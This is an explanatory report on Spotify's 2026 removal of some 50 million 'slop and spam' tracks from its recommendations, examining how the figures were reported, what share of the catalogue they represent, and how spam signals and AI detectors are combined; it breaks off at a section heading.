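# Spotify's removal of 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations

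## How music reaches Spotify and how listeners are led to it

On 20 October 2026 the music streaming service Spotify said it had removed more than 50 million tracks that it classes as "slop and spam" from its recommendations, the music its software picks for a listener. Holt (2026), in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*, pointed out that the company had not necessarily deleted the tracks.

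Spotify started in 2008 and is the largest music streaming service. In 2026 it reported 761 million users, including 293 million paying subscribers, and more than 100 million tracks. In *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists*, the company's head of music, Hellman (2026), put the number of new songs at more than 100,000 a day. Nobody can hear more than a small fraction of these songs, so a new song's prospects depend heavily on what brings it to listeners' attention.

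### From the maker to the catalogue

Musicians cannot upload recordings to Spotify themselves. Spotify directs them to distributors, companies such as DistroKid or TuneCore that deliver recordings to streaming services and pass the royalties back. If a musician has a record contract, the label probably works with a distributor already. The distributor formats the audio, attaches metadata such as the title and the artist's name, and sends the recording to the services the musician has chosen. It also checks for copyright violations and duplicates, and some distributors have a policy on AI-generated music.

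Releasing music through a distributor costs little. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago study, lists DistroKid at $24.99 a year and TuneCore at $22.99. CD Baby charged $9.99 a track and kept 9% of the royalties, while RouteNote charged nothing up front and kept 15%. About 96% of music by volume comes from outside the major labels and their subsidiaries.

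In November and December 2025 the Chicago researchers tested how closely distributors screen the music they receive. They invented 11 artists, gave each one eight songs made entirely with AI, including the lyrics and cover art, and sent each artist's songs to a different distributor. Nine of the 11 distributors approved every song, including four of the five that had a policy against AI-generated music. Horus Music rejected seven songs and RouteNote all eight, but neither gave AI as the reason. Only Amuse and Landr recognised any of the songs as AI-generated, and both allow such music. Spotify accepted all 73 songs that the distributors approved.

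The researchers excluded distributors that require proof of identity or an exclusive partnership, and they uploaded at most two songs a day to each of the rest. So the result applies to people who upload slowly through distributors without those requirements. Someone delivering thousands of tracks at once might have more trouble.

### From the catalogue to a listener

A track newly added to Spotify has no audience. People who already know the musician can search for her, though even then Spotify's software tailors the order of the results to each listener.

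She might also get onto one of the thousands of editorial playlists that Spotify's staff put together. The editors specialise in a genre, a lifestyle or a culture, and artists can pitch unreleased songs to them. Hellman says a place on one of these playlists could be a turning point in a career. Listeners have also made millions of playlists, some of which have large followings.

Spotify also recommends music to each listener. Its best-known recommendation feature, Discover Weekly, is a personal playlist of music new to the listener that refreshes every Monday. Release Radar is a similar playlist of new releases, and Autoplay plays more songs when an album ends. To choose the songs, Spotify's software builds what the company calls a taste profile from what a listener searches for, plays, skips and saves. It combines this with the listener's language, age and rough location, the habits of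 people with similar tastes, and features of the music such as genre and release date. An artist or label can also use the Discovery Mode programme to mark a song as a priority, which makes it more likely to be recommended. Spotify takes a commission on the song's streams in the parts of the service where the programme runs.

These routes influence one another. For some personal playlists, editors choose the pool of songs and software picks from it. When listeners add a track to their own playlists, Spotify uses that to help decide what else to recommend to them. This gives cheats a reason to build playlists in bulk. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) quotes Spotify as watching for "spammy playlist networks", among other tactics.

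### Why uploading in bulk can pay

Spotify doesn't pay a fixed price per play. Each month it divides its royalty pool, the money it sets aside for rights holders, according to each holder's share of all streams. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, a track must have at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. Spotify paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, so even a tiny share is worth having. Someone with a thousand tracks has a thousand chances to earn a share, but whether they make a profit depends on how much each track costs them.

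Suno and Udio brought that cost close to zero. Both are commercial generators that turn a short written request into a full-length song with vocals in about a minute, and they can also write the title and lyrics. Wu and colleagues calculate that a subscription of about $100 a year covers roughly 500 songs a month, or 6,000 a year. A distributor's annual fee of $26 or less brings the total to $126 at most, or about two cents a track. The human musicians in their data released one track a month on average, and at that rate 6,000 tracks would take 500 years. The researchers also estimate that a track with 6,000 plays a month earns around $200 a year, which is more than the total cost of making and distributing all 6,000 tracks.

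AI-generated music's share of new releases on Spotify rose quickly after the two generators arrived. Wu and colleagues matched Spotify's tracks against the labels that Deezer, a French streaming service, puts on AI-generated albums. In January 2024, less than 1% of the week's new releases were AI-generated. In the week of 3 November 2025, over 40% were: 202,046 tracks were AI-generated, 238,646 were human-made, and 60,022 could not be classified. Any mistakes Deezer's software makes also affect these counts, which leave out tracks that Spotify had already deleted.

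### Slop, spam and AI-generated music

Spam on a streaming service means tracks uploaded to game the system. In September 2025 Spotify named several such tactics: mass uploads, duplicates, tricks to climb the search results and artificially short tracks. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'* reports that the duplicates carry altered metadata and that the short tracks run just over 30 seconds, long enough to earn a royalty.

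People can inflate stream counts without AI. Fortune (2023) reported Spotify's complaint that people were cutting whale song and other background sounds into 30-second tracks and placing them one after another in playlists, without listeners noticing. An hour of these tracks produces 120 streams, compared with 20 for an hour of three-minute songs.

Slop is a vaguer word, meaning low-effort content made in bulk, often but not always with AI. Calling a track slop is partly a judgement of its quality, and Spotify uses the term without a published test for it. The company's usage has also changed slightly. Its September 2025 list of spam tactics ended with "other forms of slop", which makes spam a kind of slop, but by October 2026 it was writing "slop or spam".

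Slop and spam often overlap, as when someone floods Spotify with thousands of generated songs in the hope that a few catch on. But uploading one carefully made recording under twenty titles is spam even though the recording isn't slop, and a carelessly made AI album may be slop without being spam if the uploader uses no such tricks.

The words "slop" and "spam" don't cover all music made with AI. In an AI-generated track, the music and vocals come entirely or almost entirely from a generator such as Suno. Such a track need not be slop if its maker took care over it. In an AI-assisted track, a person has used AI for some part of the work, such as the lyrics, one instrument or the mixing. GBH (2025) gives the example of "Now and Then", the Grammy-winning song for which the surviving Beatles used AI to restore the sound of John Lennon's old demo. Spotify describes AI use in music as "a spectrum,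 not a binary".

### The comparison with email spam

Email spam works because sending a message costs so little that a handful of buyers can cover the cost of millions of ignored messages. Wu and colleagues argue that AI slop has the same economics, and they looked for the same behaviour, which they call "spray and pray".

The study defines an AI musician as anyone with at least one AI-generated track. It found that the average AI musician had uploaded 27 such tracks since 2024, about double the output of a recently active human artist. The gap between releases was 16 days, compared with more than 50 for humans. The most varied 1% of AI musicians had each worked in more than 12 genres, and some in as many as 57, which is hard to explain by broad taste. One account had over 60,000 tracks. About 93% of AI-generated tracks and 64% of human-made ones had never reached 1,000 plays, so a tiny audience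 alone is weak evidence of slop.

The researchers classed only 2.7% of AI artists as "slop artists", meaning those who released at least 30 AI-generated tracks a month. By October 2025 this small group was releasing the majority of new AI-generated music, but it had fewer hits in total than other AI artists. In the last month of data, 254 slop artists had 1,772 hits (tracks with at least 6,000 plays a month) between them, while 2,196 other AI artists had 6,703. The cut-off is rough because it treats speed as a sign of carelessness. Someone who quickly made 20 poor songs a month would not count as a slop artist.

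Unlike a spam email, which reaches the inbox whether or not anyone wants it, a track earns nothing until a person or a bot plays it. This difference matters for what Spotify did in October 2026, because a track's maker needs some way to reach strangers, and Wu and colleagues regard recommendations as the main way people discover music on Spotify. They see the distributors as a second place to apply pressure, since there are few of them and they could charge people who upload in volume more for each track.

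### How the problem became public

In June 2025 a rock band called the Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify with two albums, and a third soon followed. It had a verified profile and four named members. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* puts its audience at more than 1.4 million monthly listeners. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the songs had turned up in Discover Weekly and on outside playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. A man posing as a member of the band then discussed its use of AI with Rolling Stone and other outlets, before admitting that he had no connection to the band and had wanted to troll journalists. In July the band acknowledged on its official page that AI had composed and voiced all the music, and called the project an "artistic provocation".

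Weeks later, AI-generated songs turned up on the profiles of long-dead musicians. Tangermann, in *Spotify's Attempt to Fight AI Slop Falls on Its Face*, describes a similar case from that September involving a living musician. A single called "Silkymoon Light" appeared under the name of Volcano Choir, a side project of the Bon Iver singer Justin Vernon that had released nothing for more than a decade. Spotify took the song down after Tangermann asked about it. The company blamed gaps in the chain of labels and distributors, which let "bad actors" deliver a track to another artist's profile. The Velvet Sundown's songs stayed up, and some had passed three million plays.

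Listeners were meanwhile complaining about Discover Weekly. Tangermann, in *AI Slop Now Invading Spotify's Discover Weekly Lists*, collected posts from several sites and traced the complaints to an August 2024 thread on Spotify's own forum. One subscriber counted four AI songs among the first five on the playlist, and another counted six out of 30. These listeners were judging by ear, and their complaints cannot show how common the problem was. One post suggests why experiences differed so much. Its writer had never noticed any AI music until he played some that a friend had made, after which his recommendations filled up with it. The links that Wu and colleagues collected from Spotify's recommendation system fit that account. They found that 84% of human-made tracks led to no AI-generated tracks, but on average, nearly 40% of the recommendations from an AI-generated track led to another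 one.

Spotify's main responses came in three announcements:

- **25 September 2025:** Spotify tightened its rules on cloned voices, promised a spam filter for that autumn and backed a standard way of crediting AI use.
- **11 August 2026:** Spotify announced the AI Persona label, for artist profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. Fortune (2026) recalled the Velvet Sundown in its report.
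- **20 October 2026:** Spotify gave the figure of more than 50 million tracks taken out of recommendations. It also said it had removed over 75 million others from the service altogether, as McNeal (2026), in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, reported.

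## What Spotify announced and what its figures count

Spotify published the October figures in a newsroom post reviewing the year since its September 2025 measures. According to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026), Spotify also said in the post that it had verified more than 300,000 artists, had put the AI Persona label on thousands of profiles, and planned to give all artists more control over their profiles by the end of 2026.

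### Withheld tracks and removed tracks

*Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks* (River, 2026) quotes Spotify as saying that "AI-generated slop and spam don't belong in your recommendations" and that "this year alone" it has taken more than 50 million slop and spam tracks out of recommendations. These are "in addition to" more than 75 million "spammy tracks" that it has removed from the platform altogether for "serious or repeated violations of our rules".

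The 50 million withheld tracks stay on Spotify, but its software no longer recommends them to listeners. Spotify's editors "hold the same standard", according to the post as Paul quotes it, so these tracks should not appear on editorial playlists either. Listeners can no longer play the 75 million removed tracks on Spotify.

Spotify says it removes a track when someone has broken its rules seriously or repeatedly. To withhold a track from recommendations, it only has to identify the track as likely slop or spam, which it does by combining signals such as how listeners react to the track and how its uploader behaves.

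Holt was right to write in Engadget that Spotify "hasn't necessarily wiped" the 50 million tracks, because Spotify didn't promise that all of them are still there. For example, it could have withheld a track in March and deleted it in June after the uploader broke the rules again. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) similarly says that the tracks "haven't all been deleted". The words "in addition to" suggest that Spotify counted each track only once, but the company didn't explain how it counts a track that it first withheld and later removed.

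### How the coverage blurred the two counts

Some headlines suggested that Spotify had deleted the 50 million tracks, which it only withheld from recommendations. River's headline says that Spotify "removes" 50 million tracks and doesn't mention recommendations, although her article quotes the full passage. McNeal's says that Spotify has "wiped tens of millions of fake tracks". That roughly fits the 75 million, but the line beneath it is about the 50 million, so readers could easily think Spotify wiped those. Houghton doesn't confuse withholding with deletion, but at the end of his article he credits Spotify with "labeling and downgrading 50 million more". Spotify reported labeling thousands of artist profiles, not 50 million tracks.

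A more common mistake was to call all the tracks AI-generated. ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) describes the withheld tracks this way. Paul's headline calls the 75 million removed tracks "AI-Generated Slop or Spam", in quotation marks, although Spotify had called them only "spammy". The mistake dates from the first reports of the 75 million in September 2025, when The Quietus' *Spotify Removes 75 Million ‘Spam’ Tracks Amid AI Crackdown* also called them all AI-generated.

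Spotify's wording encourages readers to mistake the 50 million figure for a count of AI-generated tracks. In the October post, the phrase "AI-generated slop and spam" appears in the sentence before the figure. Bandwagon's *Spotify removes over 75 million AI-generated spam tracks* similarly quotes Sam Duboff, who heads artist marketing and policy at Spotify, on a visit to Australia in July 2026, describing mass-produced "AI slop" and then giving the figure of 75 million "spammy tracks".

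Yet Spotify has not said that either count is limited to AI-generated music, and much spam needs no generator.

### Which period each figure covers

Spotify's phrase "this year alone" means that the 50 million figure covers 1 January to 20 October 2026, and EconoTimes, Houghton and ROMBO Magazine understood it that way. McNeal instead wrote "over the last year", which would add about ten weeks of 2025. He may have been thinking of the first year of the new measures, which is the subject of the post.

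The word "alone" also implies that Spotify had withheld other tracks before January. Music Business Worldwide reported that by late September 2025 Spotify had begun gradually rolling out its spam filter, which tags tracks and removes them from recommendations. The 50 million excludes any tracks the filter caught in late 2025, so the total number of withheld tracks may be higher. Spotify gave no monthly breakdown, but it said it had changed its recommendation system over the previous six months, so much of the withholding may have happened since the spring.

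The 75 million figure is harder to date because people have repeated it for more than a year and given different periods for it. Besides the reports above, it appeared in TechSpot (2026), in TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) and in a blog post, *Good News! Spotify Removed 75 Million AI-Generated Slop Music Tracks* (2026).

| Date | Who gave the figure | Period given for the 75 million |
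|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Spotify | "the past 12 months alone" |
| July 2026 | Duboff, in Bandwagon | "in the last year" |
| July 2026 | TechSpot | "in 2025 alone" |
| July 2026 | TechCentral.ie | none |
| August 2026 | *Good News! Spotify Removed 75 Million AI-Generated Slop Music Tracks* | "in the last 12 months" |
| October 2026 | Spotify, in River | none |
| October 2026 | Houghton | "earlier this year" and "in the last year" |

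The figure comes from the September 2025 post and covers roughly the 12 months to 25 September 2025. The August 2026 blog post calls the announcement recent, but it quotes a sentence about royalties from the September 2025 post, which was nearly a year old by then. TechSpot's "2025 alone" is wrong for the original count, since about three months of the period fell in 2024.

The October 2026 post most likely repeats the old count, since both the number and the word "spammy" are the same as 13 months earlier. If Spotify had removed another 75 million tracks in the meantime, it could have announced a total of more than 150 million, and it would have had good reason to do so when reporting its progress.

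Duboff's remark is the main evidence against this explanation. Taken literally, "in the last year" meant July 2025 to July 2026, which overlaps the original period by only about two months. He may have been speaking loosely. Spotify may also have removed slightly more than 75 million tracks in each of two years, or removed many more and kept using the old minimum. It has not said which is true. EconoTimes was unusual in pointing out that the October post gives no period for the removals, and it reminded readers of the 2025 figure.

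Houghton writes that Spotify's approach "has already led to the removal of 75 million tracks". If that count dates from September 2025, Spotify removed those tracks before it introduced the measures that the October post reviews, so the figure can't be used to measure their effect. It also doesn't make sense to add the 75 million to the 50 million and say that Spotify dealt with 125 million tracks in a year.

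### What share of the catalogue this is

Spotify's catalogue is much larger than the "over 100 million tracks" in its standard description of itself. Hypebot's *Spotify CEO* quotes Gustav Söderström, one of Spotify's two chief executives, telling investors that the catalogue was "something like 250 million tracks". The 50 million withheld tracks are therefore much less than half of the catalogue, though the 100 million figure alone would allow a share of up to half.

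Söderström said this on 28 April 2026, according to *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026). It also cites the music data company Luminate, which counted 253 million tracks on the world's audio streaming services at the end of 2025. This count covers more than one service, so it doesn't confirm Söderström's number exactly, but it makes a total of about 250 million plausible.

The withheld tracks are therefore about a fifth of Spotify's catalogue. If the service gained 100,000 tracks a day after Söderström spoke and lost none, the catalogue had about 267 million tracks by 20 October, and the withheld tracks were just under 19% of it.

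Hypebot compared Söderström's figure of 250 million tracks with the older figure of 100 million and concluded that the catalogue had more than doubled in a year. That would take about 410,000 new tracks a day, roughly four times as many as Spotify says it receives. It is more likely that the catalogue passed 100 million long ago and Spotify didn't update its description.

Confusion about the catalogue's size also affected reports of the removed tracks. In September 2025 ZME Science called the 75 million removed tracks "nearly half" of Spotify's archive. A fair comparison has to add those tracks back to the current catalogue. Using Söderström's estimate of 250 million, the total would be 325 million, and the removed tracks would be about 23% of it. This figure is rough because the removals and the catalogue estimate come from different dates.

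A fifth of the catalogue may account for far less than a fifth of the listening. Ingham calculates from Luminate's data that 55.3 million tracks on streaming services had no plays in 2025. Some 223.8 million, about 88% of the total, had fewer than 1,000 plays each across several services. Spotify could in principle have withheld from recommendations 50 million tracks that almost nobody was hearing.

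### More tracks than Spotify received this year

According to Bandwagon, Duboff said in July that Spotify receives around 100,000 new songs a day. In Bandwagon's account, this number covers all uploads, including music by human artists, although TechSpot attributed them all to bots. Hellman gave a similar figure earlier in the year. The University of Chicago study's count for one week of November 2025 averages about 72,000 new tracks a day, excluding those that Spotify had already deleted.

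At least two fifths of the 50 million withheld tracks must have arrived before 2026. At 100,000 songs a day, Spotify received about 29.3 million songs in the 293 days from 1 January to 20 October 2026, so withholding all of them would still have left it 20.7 million short. The real proportion is surely higher, since Spotify went on recommending plenty of new music. If it withheld half of this year's uploads, for example, about 35 million of the 50 million would be older tracks.

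The daily figure may be too low. In April 2026 Deezer said it was receiving nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which made up 44% of its uploads. Ingham calculates from this that Deezer was receiving about 170,000 tracks a day in total. At that rate Spotify would have received 49.8 million tracks by 20 October, still slightly fewer than it withheld.

The 50 million figure is a poor measure of how much slop and spam arrived in 2026, because many of the tracks had been on Spotify for some time. Spotify must have gone back through its older music to find them. Dividing 50 million by 293 days gives about 171,000 tracks a day, which is the average rate at which Spotify withheld tracks, not the rate at which they were uploaded.

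Spotify said it removed 75 million tracks in the 12 months to September 2025, more than twice the 36.5 million it would receive in a year at 100,000 a day. Here too, Spotify may have removed older tracks, or the removal count may include tracks that it blocked on arrival and didn't count as uploads.

### How many of the tracks AI could have made

Deezer's reports can also be used to test the headlines that called all these tracks AI-generated. Music Business Worldwide puts Deezer's daily intake of fully AI-generated tracks at 10,000 in January 2025, 20,000 that April and 30,000 in September. Its article *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026) puts the figure at 50,000 by November. It was nearly 75,000 in April 2026.

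Deezer would have received only about 39 million fully AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and 20 October 2026, even on a deliberately high estimate. That estimate uses the higher of the two reported figures for each period between reports, and assumes 100,000 tracks a day from May 2026 onwards. If Spotify received a similar number, it would have had to go back to 2024 or earlier, when such music was much rarer, to find 50 million to withhold. It would also have had to withhold every AI-generated track it received, which is not its policy.

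The gap is far wider for the removed tracks. The same method gives about 8 million fully AI-generated tracks for the 12 months to September 2025, roughly a tenth of the 75 million that Spotify said it removed in that period.

These estimates depend on Deezer's uploads resembling Spotify's. Spammers may send more to Spotify because its audience is larger, and Deezer's software may miss some AI-generated tracks. Those differences could explain a gap of 11 million, but they would have to be enormous to explain the other gap, so most of the 75 million tracks were probably not fully AI-generated. Some may have been AI-assisted, and many could have been duplicates or short clips that spammers made without an AI generator.

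### What Spotify did not disclose

Spotify has not published the share of AI-generated tracks in each count, which would settle the question. It also has not said how many of the withheld tracks it considers slop and how many it considers spam.

Spotify also didn't say what share of streams the 50 million tracks had before it withheld them. That share would be a better measure than the number of tracks of how much slop and spam people were hearing. The closest it came was in September 2025, when Duboff said that tracks which seemed to come mainly from written prompts had a "de minimis" (negligible) "level of engagement", as Music Business Worldwide reported. He gave no number, and he was talking about AI-generated music, not slop and spam. Deezer said at the time that fully AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of its streams.

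Spotify also gave no estimate of how many withheld tracks are false positives, meaning legitimate tracks that it flagged wrongly. It knows that it can make mistakes. In 2025 it promised to introduce its spam filter slowly so as not to penalise "the wrong uploaders", and in the October post, which Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes, it concedes that AI detection "has limitations". Even if only one withheld track in a hundred were a false positive, Spotify would be keeping 500,000 legitimate tracks out of its recommendations.

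Spotify reported no outside audit of either count. An auditor could check a random sample of the withheld tracks to estimate how many are slop or spam, but would need Spotify's list of them.

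## How Spotify decides that a track is slop or spam

In September 2025, Spotify announced a spam filter that would identify uploaders and tracks involved in spam tactics, tag them and stop recommending them. Spotify planned to start cautiously and add new signals as spammers came up with new schemes.

The filter tags uploaders as well as tracks, so Spotify can use what it learns from one track to judge others from the same uploader. If someone has delivered 500 copies of the same recording, Spotify has good reason to suspect that person's next release before anyone has heard it. But wrongly tagging an uploader could remove an honest musician's whole catalogue from recommendations. Spotify hasn't said whether a tag on an uploader always applies to every track that person delivers.

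### From spam tactics to listeners' reactions

Spotify designed the 2025 filter to detect behavior such as uploading one recording many times, and said then that it treated all music equally, "regardless of the tools used to make it". By July 2026, according to Tubefilter (2026), the company was also tagging "low-effort content", and in August Spotify said that it tuned its algorithms to highlight "authentic human artists". Someone can release a low-effort track without using any tricks, so evidence of tricks was no longer enough to identify all the tracks Spotify wanted to tag.

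In the October 2026 post, as Paul quotes it, Spotify says it also studied the tracks that people were skipping, ignoring or saying they didn't want to hear, and that these were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". It gave no skip rates and didn't say how many tracks it had examined. According to EconoTimes, Spotify changed its recommendation system over six months after this study.

The post names four kinds of signal: listener engagement and feedback, upload patterns, metadata, and results from several AI detectors made by other companies. Stereogum quotes this line from the post: "No single signal catches slop or spam on its own".

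The post doesn't mention anyone listening to the tracks before Spotify withholds them. Having people do this would be expensive but possible. Spotify has withheld an average of about 171,000 tracks a day this year, and listening to 30 seconds of each day's tracks would take about 1,400 hours, or a full day's work for nearly 180 people.

### Listener engagement and feedback

Besides plays, saves and skips, Spotify can use more direct feedback. According to Spotify's guide to recommendations, listeners can tap "not interested" on a recommendation or hide a track in a playlist, and paying subscribers can snooze a track so that Spotify won't suggest it for 30 days. These reactions are useful against slop because they don't depend on how the music was made. If thousands of people hear a song and nearly all skip it, Spotify has a reason to stop recommending it.

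However, most tracks don't have thousands of listeners, and a track that nobody plays has no skip rate. A skip rate based on only a few plays is also unreliable. If listeners would skip a legitimate song half the time, there is about a 2% chance that they will skip it at least 15 times in its first 20 plays. Among a million such songs, about 20,000 would look unpopular by chance.

People also skip music they like when it comes at the wrong moment. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), a company engineer writes that sleep music made up more than 30% of his listening, so Spotify filled his recommendations with sleepy piano and synthesizer tracks, although during the day he wanted dance music, funk and West African songs. He and his colleagues found that millions of users played "functional music", such as white noise or songs for working out, and didn't want more of it in their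 recommendations. When Spotify let people exclude a playlist from their taste profile, more than 20 million used the option.

Listeners who skip a piano piece at lunchtime may be happy to hear it at midnight. Spotify could allow for this by comparing the piece with similar music that it recommended at the same time of day, but it hasn't said whether it does. Niche music such as free jazz will also do badly if Spotify recommends it mainly to people who like pop.

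Sleep music also shows how engagement can make spam look good. Someone who is asleep doesn't skip anything, so a carelessly generated rain track can play to the end night after night. The whale-song clips of 2023 similarly relied on listeners not paying attention.

Spammers can also use playlists to fake approval. Spotify hasn't defined the "spammy playlist networks" it looks for, but they are presumably groups of accounts that make large numbers of playlists to promote the same tracks. Placing an unknown track beside well-known songs on hundreds of playlists could make it look like a natural recommendation for those songs' fans. To catch this, Spotify would need to look at how the accounts and playlists are connected, but a small label with many playlists of its own artists might show some of the same connections.

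Bots that play a track without skipping could also make it look popular. Spotify has a separate policy on artificial streaming, which covers plays by bots or paid schemes. When Spotify detects such plays, it pays no royalties on them, leaves them out of public counts and charts, and doesn't let them improve a track's chances of being recommended. In serious cases it can remove the song. The policy concerns how a track got its plays, so it can apply to a good song as well as to slop. Bots that Spotify fails to detect would still distort the engagement data it uses to look for slop.

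### Upload patterns

Upload patterns are most useful for detecting mass uploads, and Spotify can use them as soon as the tracks arrive, before anyone has played them. The account with over 60,000 tracks in the University of Chicago study, for example, is very unlikely to be the result of hard work alone.

But a spammer can make the pattern less obvious by dividing the songs among invented artists. If someone spread 6,000 generated songs a year over 100 names, each name would release five a month, far below the 30 a month that the Chicago researchers used to define a slop artist. The distributor might know that one customer was behind all 100 names, but if the spammer used several distributors, each would see only some of the songs.

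Honest uploaders can also release many tracks at once. A label might put 40 years of old records online in a week, and a sound-effects library might deliver thousands of recordings. Ambient musicians who improvise long sessions and publish most of them could look suspicious for years. Spotify can avoid mistaking some of these uploaders for spammers by considering who they are and how long they have been releasing music, but newcomers have no such history.

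### Metadata

Spotify can use a track's metadata to look for several tactics, but the uploader supplies much of that metadata and can change it to avoid detection.

One of these tactics is uploading duplicates. Spammers alter the metadata, so Spotify would miss many of the copies if it compared only titles and not the audio. Duplicates give a spammer more entries in search results and more chances of a recommendation, but they divide the audience. If 10,000 plays are split equally among 20 copies of a recording, each gets 500, and none reaches the royalty threshold. The tactic makes money only if some copies get enough plays individually. Legitimate recordings often appear more than once too, for example on a single, an album and a later compilation.

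Spammers also manipulate search results, which Spotify calls "SEO manipulation" (SEO stands for search engine optimisation). They might give a track the title of a current hit, or choose an artist name one letter away from a famous one. Spotify can look for titles that closely follow popular searches, but honest musicians use such titles too. A cover normally has the same title as the original, and "Rain Sounds for Sleep" accurately describes a recording of rain.

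Spotify can easily find artificially short tracks because it knows how long each one is. But if it flagged only tracks just over 30 seconds, the minimum play that earns a royalty, spammers could make theirs 45 seconds long and still get four times as many plays an hour as from three-minute songs. A higher cutoff would catch more legitimate music, including punk songs, nursery rhymes and short album interludes. Length is better evidence when the same uploader has hundreds of short tracks, or when someone has cut a longer recording into pieces.

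Musicians can also use metadata to say that they used AI. Spotify announced support for these AI credits in 2025 and said it wouldn't rank tracks lower because musicians disclosed how they made them. Treating the credits as a sign of slop would give honest musicians a reason to leave them out, and it wouldn't catch spammers, who wouldn't fill them in anyway.

### AI detectors

AI detectors estimate from the audio whether a track is AI-generated. They work before a track has any listeners, and uploaders can't evade them by changing a title or opening another account. This makes them useful for checking new uploads by unknown artists, about which Spotify otherwise knows little.

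Even an accurate AI detector can't determine whether a track is slop or spam. It would flag a carefully made AI-generated song and pass a human-made recording that someone had uploaded under 50 titles.

Detectors also flag some human-made tracks as AI-generated and miss some that are, and Spotify expects detection to get harder as generators improve. Using detectors from several companies helps if they make different mistakes, but their agreement adds little evidence if the same unusual synthesizer sound misleads all of them.

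Spotify can exclude a musician from recommendations without judging their tracks to be slop or spam. By default, it leaves out artists with the AI Persona label, which depends on the artist's public identity rather than the quality of the songs.

### Why Spotify combines the signals

Spotify says that combining signals lets it identify likely slop or spam with greater certainty, according to *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen* (Schlinger, 2026), a German trade report on the October post. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can work.

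Suppose one track in five is slop or spam, so the odds that a given track is slop or spam are 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence multiplies these odds by how many times more common it is among slop and spam than among legitimate tracks. If a detector flags 80% of slop and spam but only 4% of legitimate tracks, a flag multiplies the odds by 20. A suspicious upload pattern might multiply them by 5 and a high skip rate by 3.

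| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Resulting odds | Chance of slop or spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A detector flags the track | 20 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The upload pattern is also suspicious | 5 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| Listeners also skip it unusually often | 3 | 75 to 1 | 99% |

Spotify would be wrong about one flagged track in six if it used the detector alone, and about one in 76 if it used all three pieces of evidence.

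Requiring all three kinds of evidence would make Spotify more certain that a track is slop or spam, but Spotify would also miss more of these tracks. Suppose half of all slop and spam tracks have a suspicious upload pattern and 60% have a high skip rate. If Spotify withheld only tracks with all three kinds of evidence, it would catch just 24% of the slop and spam, compared with 80% using the detector alone. It could catch more by withholding any track whose combined evidence was strong enough. Some spam would still escape, especially human-made spam with nothing for a detector to find.

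The 99% figure also depends on the signals being independent, meaning that a legitimate track that sets off one is no more likely than other legitimate tracks to set off the rest. This is doubtful. An ambient musician might use electronic textures that confuse a detector, release an album every fortnight and lose listeners who wanted something livelier. The kind of music she makes would then cause all three signals, and Spotify would be counting much the same evidence three times.

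Suppose that, because of this overlap, the upload pattern only doubles the odds after a detector has flagged a track, and the skip rate then multiplies them by 1.5. The final odds are 15 to 1, or about 94%, compared with 99% if the signals were fully independent. If Spotify had withheld all 50 million tracks on evidence of this strength, about 3.1 million of them would be legitimate, nearly five times the roughly 660,000 expected with independent signals.

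The probability also depends on how common slop and spam are to begin with. If only one in 100 tracks from established musicians were slop or spam, the same three independent signals would mean a track had about a 75% chance of being slop or spam, not 99%. Spotify would therefore make far more mistakes if it applied the same test to every uploader, regardless of history.

Spotify hasn't published the weights of its signals or the threshold at which it withholds a track, so nobody outside the company can replace these invented numbers with real ones. Secrecy makes it harder for spammers to stay just below the threshold, but musicians also can't check whether one unusual habit, such as releasing very short pieces, is enough to put their music at risk.

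### What the study of skipped tracks shows about AI music

The sentence from Spotify is about slop and spam, which include human-made tracks and leave out AI-generated tracks that the company considers acceptable. River instead took Spotify's study to mean that the company finds AI songs by looking at what people skip, which would suggest that listeners dislike AI music.

The pattern Spotify describes could arise even if listeners don't object to AI. Suppose they skip 60% of carelessly made songs and 30% of carefully made ones, regardless of who or what made them. The songs with the highest skip rates would then mostly be carelessly made. Many would be AI-generated, because generators make such songs cheap to produce in bulk.

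The study's reasoning may also be circular, because skips are among the signals that Spotify uses to identify slop and spam. If Spotify tagged some tracks partly because people skipped them, many skipped tracks would inevitably have tags. The study is better evidence if Spotify tagged the tracks beforehand using only uploads, metadata and detectors, because listeners' behaviour would then independently support the tags. The phrase "ones identified as slop or spam" suggests that the tags came first, but Spotify hasn't explained how it assigned them.

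Spotify started with the tracks that people rejected and found that these were consistently slop or spam. It didn't report how many tagged tracks people enjoyed. Some of those could be false positives, and a study that starts with rejected tracks would miss them even if the tags were independent.

Spotify has given another figure that seems to show a lack of interest in AI music. According to Schlinger, the company says that tracks which are very likely AI-generated fall short of the 1,000-stream royalty threshold ten times more often. If this compares the percentage of tracks that fall short in each group, it can be true only if no more than 10% of the other tracks fall short. In the Chicago data, 64% of human-made tracks and 93% of AI-generated ones did, a much smaller difference. Spotify may be comparing something else, such as the total number of tracks in each group. In any case, most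 tracks below the threshold have had too few listeners to show whether people would like them.

Some AI-generated songs, such as the Velvet Sundown's, have had large audiences. But play counts don't show how many people skipped the songs, or how many would have played them if they had known AI made them.

To test whether listeners dislike how AI-generated music sounds, Spotify could match AI-generated tracks that it hasn't tagged as slop or spam with human-made tracks of the same genre and similar popularity, then recommend them at random to similar listeners without labeling them. If people skipped the AI-generated tracks more often, they would be reacting to something in the sound. Repeating the test with labels would show how much knowing that a song is AI-generated puts people off.

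## How software detects AI-generated music and how often it errs

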